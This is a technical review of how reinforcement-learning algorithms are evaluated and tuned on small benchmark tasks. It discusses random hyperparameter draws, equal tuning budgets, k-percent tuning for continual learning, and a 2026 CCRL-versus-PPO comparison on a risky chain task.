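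### What makes an algorithm complete

Jordan and colleagues call an algorithm complete on an environment if it can run given only basic facts about that environment, such as the number of actions. It can fix its other settings in advance, compute them from a formula, adjust them while it learns, or draw them at random. It can also search for good settings, but only within the run being scored and without using results from earlier runs.

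MC-AIXI isn't complete, because its designers chose an exploration schedule for each of the nine problems. It would be complete if it drew its decay factor at random from the four values they used and kept its other settings the same on every problem. Its score on the 1d-maze would then average runs that stop exploring within a thousand steps with runs that explore for millions.

Researchers usually search for good hyperparameters, keep the best configuration, and run it many times with new seeds. This ignores the experience used in the search, so it can favour an algorithm that works only after heavy tuning. The error bars are also too narrow, because they include the variation between the final runs but not the variation in which configuration the search selects. A second team that repeated the whole study might select a different configuration and get a result well outside the original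 error bars.

An earlier thesis by Dabney (2014) proposed scoring an algorithm by a weighted average over every step of its hyperparameter search. Each result then requires a full search, so with 50 settings per search, 100 independent results would take 5,000 runs, while a complete algorithm would take 100.

### Settings drawn at random

None of the algorithms Jordan and colleagues tested had a rule for choosing all its hyperparameters, so each run drew them from fixed ranges. The table gives some of the ranges for the gridworlds and other tasks with few states.

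| Hyperparameter | Used by | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rate ε | Sarsa(λ) and Q(λ) | 0 to 1, uniform |
| Trace setting λ | All | 0 to 1, uniform |
| Learning rate α | Algorithms that don't set their own | 0.001 to 0.1, uniform on a logarithmic scale |
| Discount factor γ | All | 0.95 to 0.9999, usually near the top |
| Passes over each batch | PPO | 1 to 10, uniform |

The range for ε is very wide and hard to reconcile with the results. The paper defines a run's score as its average return over all of training. One task is a ten-state chain in which the agent needs nine moves to reach the goal and gets −1 for each. With ε = 0.5, even an agent that knew the best policy would need about 17 moves, for a return of about −17, yet the best algorithm averaged −9.2. The experiment probably used much less exploration than the listed range implies, or left exploratory moves out of the score.

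### Combining the scores

To compare results across environments, Jordan and colleagues use the probability that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of another. (The CDF normalisation in the six-task benchmark is a simpler version of this.) If P_ijk is the probability that algorithm i beats algorithm k in environment j, then the overall score of algorithm i is the weighted average

y_i = Σ_j Σ_k q_jk P_ijk

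The weights q come from an imaginary game between two players. The first picks an algorithm and tries to make it win as often as possible, while the second picks the environment and a rival algorithm to make the first player's algorithm lose. The weights are the second player's mix of choices at equilibrium.

The game is meant to stop anyone from biasing the average through the choice of environments. If 14 of 15 tasks were near copies of a maze that suited one algorithm, a plain average would rank that algorithm first. In the game, the second player can concentrate on the fifteenth task, so the extra copies make little difference.

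The weights depend on the measured scores, so they are uncertain too. Jordan and colleagues first put a band around each algorithm's distribution of scores in each environment. They then find the lowest and highest overall score each algorithm could have under any weights consistent with those bands. They prove that all the resulting intervals hold at once with at least the stated probability, here 95%. Keeping the bands narrow requires many runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the bands for 11 algorithms and 15 environments extend 0.02 to either side with 10,000 runs of each algorithm in each environment, but 0.38 with 30 runs.

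### Eleven algorithms on fifteen small tasks

Eight of the environments were gridworlds and chains, each in two sizes, with and without random slips. The others were CartPole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and four versions of Pinball, in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. Most runs lasted 100 episodes. The environment's dynamics changed slightly with each run, to discourage the overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues had described.

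The study tested three versions each of Sarsa(λ), Q(λ) and an actor-critic method (AC). The basic version used a randomly drawn learning rate, the second scaled the rate to the number of features, and the third used Parl2, an existing method that adapts the rate during the run. The study also tested NAC-TD, an actor-critic method with three learning rates, and PPO. It ran each algorithm 10,000 times in each environment, for a total of 1.65 million runs.

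| Algorithm | Score | 95% interval | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa-Parl2 | 0.46 | 0.39–0.55 | 1–2 |
| Q-Parl2 | 0.44 | 0.38–0.56 | 1–2 |
| AC-Parl2 | 0.16 | 0.08–0.31 | 3–11 |
| Sarsa(λ), scaled | 0.09 | 0.03–0.23 | 3–11 |
| AC, scaled | 0.09 | 0.03–0.21 | 3–11 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 0.08 | 0.03–0.20 | 3–11 |
| AC | 0.08 | 0.03–0.20 | 3–11 |
| Q(λ), scaled | 0.07 | 0.02–0.20 | 3–11 |
| Q(λ) | 0.06 | 0.02–0.18 | 3–11 |
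| NAC-TD | 0.05 | 0.02–0.16 | 3–11 |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.02–0.17 | 3–11 |

Even 10,000 runs per pair were only enough to separate the top two algorithms from the rest. That difference is large, but a comparison of tuned scores would not have shown it, because all the algorithms played close to optimally with their best settings. They differed in how often a random setting led to failure, and the Parl2 versions rarely failed. AC-Parl2 may have done worse than the other two because it still drew its actor's learning rate at random.

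### Nobody tunes by random draw

People who use PPO start from published defaults and adjust them. For the tasks with continuous states, this study instead drew PPO's learning rate from a range that spans a factor of a thousand, so an average over random settings may describe an agent that nobody would run.

Jordan and colleagues reply that poor results from random settings only show that nobody yet knows how to set the hyperparameters automatically. If experts know how, they can write that knowledge into the algorithm's definition, and its score will rise. Better rules for choosing settings would then count as research results. Jordan and colleagues admit that their ranges reflect their own experience, but anyone can inspect the ranges and test whether they favour one algorithm.

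This is a good defence of the method, but it supports the ranking less well. The study didn't use PPO's published defaults, and it paired PPO with linear functions instead of the usual neural networks. PPO's last place therefore reflects these choices as well as the algorithm. Omi and colleagues built shared defaults from other environments, and these achieved half the gain from full tuning. Using such defaults would be a fairer way to complete an algorithm.

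The ranges also allow hidden tuning. Jordan and colleagues warn against fitting them to a particular set of environments, but a researcher who narrows them after seeing results on these 15 tasks has tuned across environments without reporting it.

### An equal chance to tune

On a rival view, a comparison is fair if every method gets the same opportunity to be tuned. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) recommend giving the new method and its baselines the same tuning budget and search space. Researchers who reuse published settings should report how the settings were found, and retune if they can't establish that the conditions match.

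The best argument for this view is that a result from a badly tuned baseline is no evidence about the method itself. The imagined Lunar Lander comparison had this flaw because DQN kept settings chosen for another task. Until someone retunes the baseline, the published ranking may be backwards, and running more seeds would only make it look more certain. Comparing agents on randomly drawn settings doesn't solve this problem, since many of those runs are badly tuned too.

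Researchers can easily handicap a baseline by accident. Eimer and colleagues varied a hyperparameter in 126 cases, and the worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only seven of them. Yet many papers tune only two or three hyperparameters.

The two views amount to scoring algorithms at different tuning budgets. For example, algorithm A might score 0.9 with a tenth of its possible settings and 0 with the rest, while algorithm B scores 0.5 with any setting. If a user tries N random settings and keeps the best, A's expected score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^N).

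| Settings tried | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 25 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

B is the better choice for someone who can try up to seven settings, and A for someone who can try more. A researcher who has done a random search already has the data to plot this curve, which would let readers look up the score for their own budget. If runs are noisy, the researcher would have to rerun the best settings on new seeds and report those scores, or the curve would rise too fast.

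### Equal settings, steps or hours

An equal budget could mean the same number of settings tried, the same number of environment steps or the same computing time. Settings are the easiest to count, but counting them favours algorithms with few hyperparameters. Suppose each hyperparameter works in half its range and all of them have to be right. With 6 hyperparameters, one random setting in 64 works, so 200 tries should find about three. With 12, only one in 4,096 works, and 200 tries have about a 5% chance of finding any.

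In their study of offline learning, Omi and colleagues gave most algorithms about 200 trials on each data set, although they tuned between 6 and 12 hyperparameters per algorithm in continuous control. IQL, which overtook BCQ after tuning, had 7 and BCQ had 11, so the equal number of trials may have helped IQL.

The handicap is usually smaller than this calculation suggests, because only a few hyperparameters matter much on any one task. For the algorithm with 12 hyperparameters, the top three accounted for about 75% of the measured sensitivity on a typical data set. Eimer and colleagues also found that one or two hyperparameters dominated in each environment. But the dominant ones differed between environments, so a researcher can't safely drop the others from the search.

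Equal computing time favours fast algorithms. At the speeds in the six-task benchmark, a tile-coded learner could try ten settings in the time a neural network needs for one. Equal environment steps favour algorithms that do a lot of planning or updating between steps. Someone training a physical robot probably cares most about steps, and someone with a fast simulator about computing time. All three measures leave out the informal trials that researchers run on a new method during development but not on the methods they compare it with.

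### Automatic search and hand-tuned settings

Equal tuning is more practical if the search takes little compute. A grid with three values for each of seven hyperparameters has 2,187 points. Eimer and colleagues searched over as many as 11 hyperparameters with a total budget of ten full training runs. They compared random search with two more elaborate tools, DEHB and PB2. DEHB tries many settings in short runs and continues only with the promising ones. PB2 trains several agents in parallel, replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones, and changes their settings during training, so it can find a schedule of settings.

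They report that such tools match or beat "grid search" with less than a twelfth of the budget. They compared the tools with published, hand-tuned settings rather than a grid they ran themselves. The published settings for IDAAC, a method for learning to play video games, had taken 810 runs to find. The table gives average ranks (1 is best) over three games for IDAAC and three Brax tasks for PPO.

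| Tasks and budget | DEHB | Random search | Published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games, 16 runs | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Games, 64 runs | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Brax, 16 runs | 1.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Brax, 64 runs | 1.0 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

DEHB did slightly better than the published settings each time, and random search did worse. A good search tool can therefore compete with careful hand tuning on a much smaller tuning budget, although six tasks are a small sample. The budget comparison applies only to the games, because the source of the PPO settings for Brax doesn't describe how they were tuned.

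### Settings that fail on new seeds

A search can also pick settings that do well only on the seeds it used. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, then retrained it with the chosen settings on ten new seeds. The table gives the average return with its sign reversed, which is roughly the number of steps the agent needs to swing up the arm, so lower is better. An episode lasts at most 500 steps.

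| Tuning seeds per setting | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
| 10 | 156 | 465 | 108 | 100 |

With one seed per setting, DEHB looked better than random search during tuning but did much worse on new seeds. Comparing a score of 71 from the tuning seeds with a score of 137 from new seeds would suggest a big improvement, even though both scores come from PPO.

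Eimer and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the tuning seeds. That plausibly explains random search's result with one seed, but luck can hardly explain DEHB's result with five. If each run either succeeds in about 79 steps or fails completely, an average of 465 steps means that about 8% of runs succeed. The chance of all five seeds succeeding would then be about 1 in 250,000. Something else probably differed between the search and the test. For example, DEHB may have chosen settings that did well in short runs but became unstable in full-length ones.

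They also conclude that tuning on more than three seeds generally makes the final result worse, because the search becomes harder. The evidence is mixed. With random search, ten seeds did about as well as three on Acrobot, and slightly better for SAC on Pendulum (150 against 159).

### Why 25 to 50 trials

Omi and colleagues used their 160,000 offline training runs to estimate how many trials a fair comparison needs. Tuning reversed the order of IQL and BCQ, and it also raised the rank of behaviour cloning, a simple method that imitates the recorded actions. Earlier studies often ranked behaviour cloning near the bottom, but after tuning it was closer to the middle in continuous control, and a version that imitates only the better recordings came first on Atari.

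They measured how quickly shorter searches approached the results of the full search of about 200 trials. In continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. On Atari, the ranking was mostly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best score kept rising. They recommend 25 to 50 trials as a practical compromise. In continuous control, a researcher with this budget could find good settings for every algorithm and still rank the algorithms wrongly.

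Trying more settings was usually more informative than adding seeds. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and data set, or 83% without outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, scores varied about equally between settings and between seeds. Omi and colleagues therefore scored each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of trials, a compromise between Jordan's average over all random settings and the usual single best result. In continuous control, this score ranked the algorithms in nearly the same order as separate runs with new seeds did.

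The recommended budget still requires a lot of compute. The whole study took nearly a million GPU-hours, or about six per training run, so 25 to 50 trials would take 150 to 300 GPU-hours for each algorithm on each data set.

The figure also comes only from offline tasks, which have no exploration to tune. In online learning, a poor exploration schedule can keep the agent from ever receiving a reward, so that all values of the other hyperparameters look equally bad. A search might need more trials as a result.

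### Cheaper tests of tuning methods

With *ARLBench*, Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024) reduced the computation needed to compare tuning methods such as DEHB and PB2. They trained PPO, DQN and SAC with 256 hyperparameter settings each and ten seeds per setting, on up to 21 environments that included classic control tasks and gridworlds. For each algorithm, they selected a small subset of environments whose scores best predict the average over all of them. With these subsets and faster implementations, testing a tuning method with a budget of 32 full runs and ten seeds takes 937 GPU-hours. The same test on all the environments with a popular software library would take 8,163.

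Becktepe and colleagues also published the data from more than 100,000 runs, which took 32,588 GPU-hours. Another benchmark, HPO-RL-Bench, avoids training by letting a tuning method look up the score of each setting it proposes in a table. They report that the table covers five algorithms and 22 environments with three seeds each, but at most three hyperparameters, compared with 10 to 13 in ARLBench.

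These resources help people who develop tuning methods more than people who develop learning algorithms. A new learning algorithm has no entries in the table, so its designers must still run their own search. ARLBench's subsets also predict average performance, so a failure on a single task, such as DeepQ's on Cliffworld, might not show up in them.

### When benchmarks cost too much

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue that rigorous benchmarks require too much computation to be the main evidence for an algorithm. They ran eight of the complete algorithms from the 2020 study about 334,000 times on each of 14 small environments and treated the results as the ground truth. They then simulated smaller studies with 10 to 1,000 seeds.

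They concluded that standard 95% confidence intervals can't be trusted with fewer than 100 seeds for each algorithm in each environment. Many highly cited papers use one, three or five. With the game-based weights, identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, unless one algorithm was better everywhere. The ranking also depended on how they normalised the scores, which more seeds can't fix. Q-Parl2 came second when they used the probability of beating other runs, but last of the eight when they used ratios of average scores.

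The argument about computing time is much weaker for toy environments. Testing eight algorithms on 14 tasks with 100 seeds takes 11,200 runs. Rajan and colleagues measured 35 seconds for a toy run of DQN, and at that speed all the runs would take four and a half days on one processor core. The same number of Atari runs, at four CPU-days each, would take more than 120 years of processor time.

Jordan and colleagues also complain that benchmarks, at any scale, can show which algorithm did better but not why. They want researchers to rely more on controlled experiments on how an algorithm works, which they call scientific testing. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement-learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, 91% had a benchmark and 35% had an experiment of this kind.

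Their own example uses a four-room gridworld. One goal is 10 steps from the start and gives a reward of 5, and another is 17 steps away and gives 10. They compared two ways to make Sarsa(λ) explore. One adds a bonus of β/√n to the reward for an action the agent has taken n times in that state. The other starts more episodes in states the agent has rarely visited.

The agent practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had faded when β was large, and often got stuck at the nearer goal when β was small. A benchmark of the bonus method with one tuned β would have hidden this dependence on the size of the rewards. Starting in rarely visited states made the agent spend more time in the far room, with both values of β tested, and improved its policy over more of the grid. But no method's value estimates came close to the optimal ones. Jordan and colleagues suspect that this was partly because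 the learning rate never decreased, which another small experiment could test.

These experiments used many seeds, running each method 100 times, and relied on fixed settings, including ε = 0.02 and λ = 0.9. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks as a check that an idea works outside controlled conditions, but with more modest claims and a report of where the algorithm fails. That suits a paper about a mechanism such as the exploration bonus. But a claim that one agent can handle many different tasks is about performance, and the only way to test it is to run that agent on all of them.

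## Tuning on only the first part of an agent's life

Some agents, such as one that controls a water treatment plant for years, must keep learning for as long as they operate. Researchers call this continual or lifelong reinforcement learning. Nobody knows in advance how long such an agent will run or what will change around it, but researchers usually tune it as if they knew. They run each setting for the full length of the experiment and keep the best one. On Atari, this can mean testing each setting for 200 million frames and then reporting results over the same number.

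Tuning over an agent's whole life selects a setting that reflects events the agent hasn't met yet. If the environment changes every 10,000 steps, the search favours a learning rate that suits that interval. It also favours an exploration schedule that ends at a good time for the exact length of the run. Someone who installs the agent in a real plant would know neither the interval nor the run length.

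### The k-percent protocol

Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, proposed restricting tuning to the first k percent of the agent's life. For a run of n steps, the experimenter does the following:

1. Run every setting for only 0.01kn steps, with several seeds.
2. Pick the setting that did best over that period.
3. Start a new agent with this setting and run it for all n steps, several times, without any further changes.

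With n = 10 million and k = 1, each tuning trial lasts 100,000 steps, and later performance can't influence the choice of hyperparameters. The team tried three criteria for the best hyperparameters: the highest average over the trial, the highest score in its last 10%, and the highest score for the worst seed.

The limit applies to each trial, not to the whole search. The values listed for DQN on one task make 960 combinations, so a full sweep with ten seeds takes 960 million steps, nearly ten times as many as the ten final runs. The same sweep on a real plant would require restarting it 9,600 times, which is not feasible. Hakhverdyan's *Accounting for Hyperparameter Tuning in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises typical evaluations for not showing how much data such searches use. Mesbahi and colleagues present their protocol as a way to judge algorithms, not to tune an agent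 for real use.

### DQN and SAC after the trial ends

They tested DQN in three environments and SAC in one, with ten full-length runs of each chosen setting.

| Environment | Algorithm | Full run (steps) | Tuning trial (steps) | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-stationary Catch | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | Two entries in the observation swap places every 10,000 steps |
| Continuing Cart-pole | DQN | 10 million | 100,000 | Nothing |
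| Jelly Bean World | DQN | 1.5 million | 300,000 | The values of some items swap every 150,000 steps |
| Quadruped | SAC | 1 million | 10,000 random, then 10,000 of learning | The task switches from walking to running halfway |

In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling balls. Jelly Bean World is an endless gridworld with items to collect or avoid. Trials in Jelly Bean World cover 20% of the run so that the agent sees both versions of the rewards once.

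DQN's performance collapsed on Catch and Cart-pole after the first 100,000 steps, regardless of the criterion used to choose its hyperparameters. In Jelly Bean World, it did better than an agent with default settings at first but worse over the whole run. SAC also did better than with its default settings at first, while the task was walking, but its performance then dropped and it learned almost nothing about running.

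The team shows the size of these losses only in plots. The Cart-pole plots are easy to misread because the score is the share of steps on which the pole is up. An agent whose pole falls every 20 steps, about as often as under random play, scores 0.95, while one whose pole falls every 1,000 steps scores 0.999. The plots cover a range of about 0.88 to 1, so a drop in score that looks small can mean the agent has practically stopped balancing the pole.

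Tuning on short trials favoured settings that made agents learn quickly. On Catch, tuning on one percent of the lifetime gave a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the full lifetime gave 0.0001. On Cart-pole, the corresponding values of ε were 0.01 and 0.1. Agents tuned on short trials also tended to start updating their networks sooner. Picking the setting whose worst seed performed best gave more cautious settings but did not prevent the collapse.

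The SAC result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search let the agent store at most 10,000 past steps, while the default agent stored up to 1,000,000. The failure at running may come partly from this small memory, which a longer trial with the same search couldn't have fixed. Leaving larger memories out of the search is hard to avoid, though, because in a trial of 20,000 steps, a memory of 1,000,000 steps works the same as one of 20,000.

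DQN's full-length performance on Catch and Cart-pole generally improved with longer trials, across eight values of k from 1 to 100. The pattern was less regular for modified versions of DQN. Mesbahi (2024), a master's thesis also called *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, describes one version that did better on Cart-pole with k = 5 than with k = 10. Over the first 10% of the run, the setting chosen at k = 10 scored 0.9942 and the one chosen at k = 5 scored 0.9926, but over the first 5% their scores were 0.9911 and 0.9921. Mesbahi attributes the poor choice at k = 10 to scores that were too close to separate and suggests using more seeds. But 0.9942 and 0.9926 correspond to a fall about every 172 steps and every 135 steps, so the lead at 10% may have been real but temporary.

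### Which methods kept learning

Neural networks can gradually lose their ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. For example, some units may get stuck at zero, or the weights may grow very large. Mesbahi and colleagues added several existing remedies to DQN and tuned each one on the same short trials.

| Method | What it does | Catch, k = 1 | Cart-pole, k = 1 | Jelly Bean World, k = 20 |
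|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 regularisation | Keeps weights small | Good | Softens the collapse but keeps declining | Helps |
| W0 regularisation | Keeps weights near their starting values | Good | Softens the collapse but keeps declining | Helps most |
| CReLU | Gives each unit two outputs, so that one can respond when the other is zero | Good | Good under one criterion of three | Collapses after the third swap |
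| PT-DQN | Adds a fast-learning network, which it regularly resets or decays, to a slow one | Good | Fairly steady under two criteria | Helps |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the activity within each layer | Fails under two criteria | Good under all three | Fails |

PT-DQN was the most consistent. The paper also describes layer normalisation as robust, but that is true only in Cart-pole. With SAC, CReLU was the best single remedy, and combining it with weight normalisation worked even better. W0 regularisation, the most effective remedy in Jelly Bean World, made SAC worse.

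So the remedy is another setting that may need to change with the environment. The two regularisation methods also add a hyperparameter with three values to try, so their search is larger than plain DQN's.

### A different headline in 2025

The claims changed between versions of this work. The first version, *Tuning for the Unknown* (Mesbahi, Mastikhina and colleagues, 2024), used only one-percent tuning and reported that performance eventually dropped in every case as the lifetime grew. The thesis reports that this happened in many cases. The version published at ICML, *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (2025), emphasizes comparisons between algorithms. When the researchers tuned over the whole lifetime, "all algorithms equally succeed", so the experiment couldn't identify which ones suit continual learning. Recent continual-learning algorithms beat the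 standard ones when tuning used only a fraction of the lifetime.

The ranking's dependence on trial length is a better argument than DQN's collapse because it was much less obvious in advance. Some loss was almost certain, since, apart from noise, a setting chosen on 1% of the run can't have a higher average over the whole run than one chosen for that average. But an algorithm may do well under this protocol either because it keeps its ability to learn or because the setting that suits it early on happens to suit it later as well. Both are useful to someone who can't retune, though only the first is progress on loss of plasticity.

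### A goal that moves halfway

A small example shows how a sensible short trial can go wrong. An agent stands in a room with 100 doors, and at each step it goes through one door and returns. One door leads to the goal and gives a reward of 1, and every other door gives 0.5. The agent uses a learning rate of 1, so it learns a door's reward in one visit. Its estimates start at zero, so without exploration it would usually stay with the first door it tried.

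The full run lasts 1,000,000 steps. At step 500,000 the goal moves to another door, and the old door drops to 0.6. The experimenter doesn't know about this change and tunes on a 10,000-step trial. The table gives the expected reward per step for three ways of exploring.

| Exploration rate | 10,000-step trial | Before the goal moves | After it moves | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
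| Constant, 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Constant, 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The trial ranks them in exactly the wrong order. The linear schedule makes 500 random moves, which almost always find the goal, and then loses no more reward to exploration. (Linear schedules that last 100 or 10,000 steps would score only 0.69 and 0.75 in the trial.) But with ε at zero, the agent never leaves the old door after the goal moves, and loses about 200,000 in reward. With ε = 0.01, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying the new door at each step, so it takes 10,000 steps on average to find the goal and loses about 4,000.

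Stretching the linear schedule over the whole run doesn't help. The agent would find the new goal quickly, but half of all its moves would be random, and it would average only 0.75. Restarting with doubled run lengths would also let the agent find the new goal eventually, though perhaps long after the goal moved.

A search over the full lifetime could find a schedule that does better than any of these by dropping to zero early and rising again at step 500,000, when the goal moves. It would score almost 1, but only because it is timed to the move. If the goal moved at step 300,000 instead, the agent would spend 200,000 steps at the wrong door.

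Tuning can also choose a constant rate that is too high, since 0.1 does better than 0.01 in the trial. In the Cart-pole experiment, the short trials instead led to an ε that was too low. Whether the chosen value is too high or too low depends on whether exploration improves performance within the trial.

The example also relies on the old door still giving a higher reward than most others. In a grid where every move gives a reward of −1, if the exit disappeared, the agent's value estimates for the old route would fall until other moves looked better. It would then start searching even with ε = 0, unless its learning rate had also shrunk to nearly zero.

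### When the run length is fair to use

If the goal never moved, the linear schedule would be the better choice, averaging 0.996 over a million steps compared with 0.990 for a constant ε of 0.01. An experimenter who knew the run length could do better still, because the best linear schedule lasts about 900 steps for a run of 10,000 and about 1,800 for a run of a million. Missing the goal loses more reward in a longer run, so more exploration is worthwhile. Using the run length to tune the schedule is fair when the task is fixed and the user will also know the run length.

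Several toy comparisons meet this condition. In the TempoRL gridworlds, the mazes and the length of training never changed, so a linear schedule that ended with the run was legitimate, even if it suited Q-learning badly. Auer and colleagues also kept their seven bandits fixed for a known number of pulls. They searched for a separate c on each bandit, but that is a different problem.

The nine MC-AIXI problems were also fixed, so each schedule could reasonably match its problem. But in the unknown environments AIXI is meant for, a designer would know neither the task nor how long it lasts.

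In Hutter and Legg's chain with switching rewards, the first part of the agent's life clearly doesn't represent the rest. Someone who tuned on the steps before the first switch would probably have chosen λ = 1, which doesn't discount old experience, although a slightly lower value did best over the whole run.

Continuing Cart-pole is a less clear case because the environment never changes and the experimenters knew the run would last 10 million steps. Anyone who only wants the best score over those steps can tune on all of them. The collapse matters if the agent will run for an unknown time, or if its operator can't test the whole run in advance.

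### Choosing a horizon without a natural end

The k-percent protocol still requires choosing k. In *The Cell Must Go On*, Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2026) object that tuning on a shorter interval risks overfitting to it. Their environment, AgarCL, is a version of the online game Agar.io, in which cells grow by absorbing smaller ones. AgarCL never resets, and growing changes how fast the agent moves and how much it sees.

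DQN, PPO and SAC were not tuned on the full game, which lasted 160 million frames. They reused the settings that had worked best in a similar but shorter mini-game, where tuning trials lasted 20 million frames. All three failed to learn an effective policy in the full game. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the borrowed settings, because no search was run on the full game. Such a search would have taken a lot of computing time, since one SAC run took more than a week.

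In an easier version, PPO learned a reasonable policy, but its performance began to decline before 100 million frames. Performance did not decline when PPO was combined with any of three remedies for loss of plasticity, even though the remedies used standard hyperparameters. This agrees with the 2025 result of Mesbahi and colleagues, but the runs varied a lot and none of the methods performed well. Mohamed and colleagues leave open how to choose settings when a task has no natural length.

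Tuning on early tasks is another option. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) tunes PPO on the first task of a sequence, partly to save computation and partly because a real user wouldn't know the later tasks. It tunes the continual-learning methods on the first two tasks and includes the score on returning to the first, because forgetting can be measured only after the task changes. As a result, the continual-learning methods are tuned across a task change, but PPO is not.

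Some researchers tune on only part of the run without calling it a protocol. In *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the final runs are twice as long as the tuning trials (k = 50). Some other runs last about a billion steps, compared with trials of 40 or 120 million. The learning rate is constant, so no schedule runs out in the longer runs.

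*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) recommends fixing and publishing the length of an evaluation beforehand, and keeping its seeds hidden during development. Fixing the length stops researchers from choosing one that favors their agent. But publishing it also lets designers fit a schedule to that exact length, so the recommendation would need to be combined with a limit on the length of tuning trials.

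Testing such limits takes little compute in toy environments. *Forager* (2026) provides a family of small, very fast worlds that reproduce loss of plasticity, and designers can vary the size, the agent's field of view and the rewards. The paper suggests that designers can work on particular tasks without risking overfitting because new tasks are easy to create. This holds only if they run the finished agent, with its settings unchanged, on worlds they didn't use for tuning.

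An agent could also choose its settings during its life, making the search part of the run. *Improved Training Mechanism for Reinforcement Learning via Online Model Selection* (2025) trains five PPO agents with learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.000001 and compares six methods for deciding which agent to use. A UCB rule, like the one for bandits, led early in training but levelled off towards the end. Unlike a bandit lever's average reward, a learning agent's reward changes as it trains, so the rule can commit to an agent that improves quickly at first before a slower one can overtake it. Tuning on the first one percent of an agent's life has the same problem.

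## What a report must state: a 2026 toy-problem study

The same score means different things depending on whether the researchers tuned hyperparameters for each environment, used one setting for all of them, drew settings at random or tuned on short trials. Readers can tell which only if the paper describes the search. A study from October 2026 describes its search in more detail than most, so readers can work out which of its claims the results support.

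### A chain that rewards patience

*Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning* (Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a policy-learning method called CCRL and compared it with PPO on a toy task, the Risky Chain. The chain has N states. In every state except the last, the agent can either end the episode for a reward of 1 or move to the next state for a reward of −5. In the last state, one action gives a reward of 100 and the other gives −80. The best possible return is 100 − 5(N − 1), or 85 for a chain of four states.

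The task is misleading early in training. An agent that acts at random earns an average of 10 in the last state. In a four-state chain, working backwards from that average gives a value of −5.5 for moving on from the first state under random play, compared with 1 for leaving. PPO evaluates each action by what the current policy would earn afterwards, so its first updates tend to favour leaving.

CCRL can link several decisions in one update. At each step t, its objective multiplies the action's advantage by

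ρ_{t−k+1} × … × ρ_{t−1} × ρ_t

where ρ is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose an update would double the probability of moving on in the two states before the last, and also of the right action in the last state. The good ending then counts twice as much as before with k = 1, and eight times as much with k = 3, which gives credit to the two decisions that led there. With k = 1, CCRL judges decisions one at a time, as PPO does, so that version is a control for the effect of linking them.

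### Ten seeds for the grid, 300 for the finalists

The paper prints the values it tried for both methods.

| Hyperparameter | PPO | CCRL |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the hidden layer | 16, 32 | 16, 32 |
| Policy learning rate | 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.1 |
| Critic learning rate | 0.05, 0.1 | – |
| Training passes per update | 10, 20, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Limit on policy change | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 |
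| How CCRL measures that change | – | 3 options |
| Solver rounds, iterations and step size | – | 2 values each |
| λ | 0.95, 1 | 0.95, 1 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0, 7, 15, 30, 50, 80 | 0, 7, 15, 30, 50, 80 |
| Number of settings | 1,296 | 6,912 (the paper states 3,456) |

Tuning had two stages:

1. Run every setting on 10 seeds and rank the settings by average return over the whole of training.
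2. Run the best 12 on 300 new seeds, and report the one with the highest final return.

Each run consisted of 200 updates with 128 episodes each. Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the whole search for chains of four, five and six states and, for CCRL, for every k from 1 to the length of the chain. That makes three searches for PPO and 15 for CCRL, with no settings carried over between them.

The table gives the results on the 300 seeds, scaled so that random play scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. Brackets show the average number of updates before an agent reached 90% of the best return.

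| Method | 4 states | 5 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.939 (3.9) | 0.920 (5.4) | 0.916 (9.4) |
| CCRL, k = 1 | 1.000 (1.3) | 0.980 (5.7) | 1.000 (1.6) |
| CCRL, k = 2 | 0.990 (3.2) | 0.960 (9.2) | 1.000 (1.4) |
| CCRL, k = chain length | 1.000 (1.2) | 1.000 (1.2) | 1.000 (1.3) |

### Which claims the results support

On each chain, the search's best CCRL setting did better than its best PPO setting. The standard errors for PPO are about 0.015, so chance doesn't explain the gap.

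The linked-decisions explanation is much weaker. CCRL with k = 1 doesn't link decisions, yet it matched the full-length version's final return on the four- and six-state chains and beat PPO on all three chains. On the five-state chain, k = 2 did worse than k = 1. Most of CCRL's advantage over PPO must therefore come from something else, perhaps the way it solves for each update or limits the change in policy.

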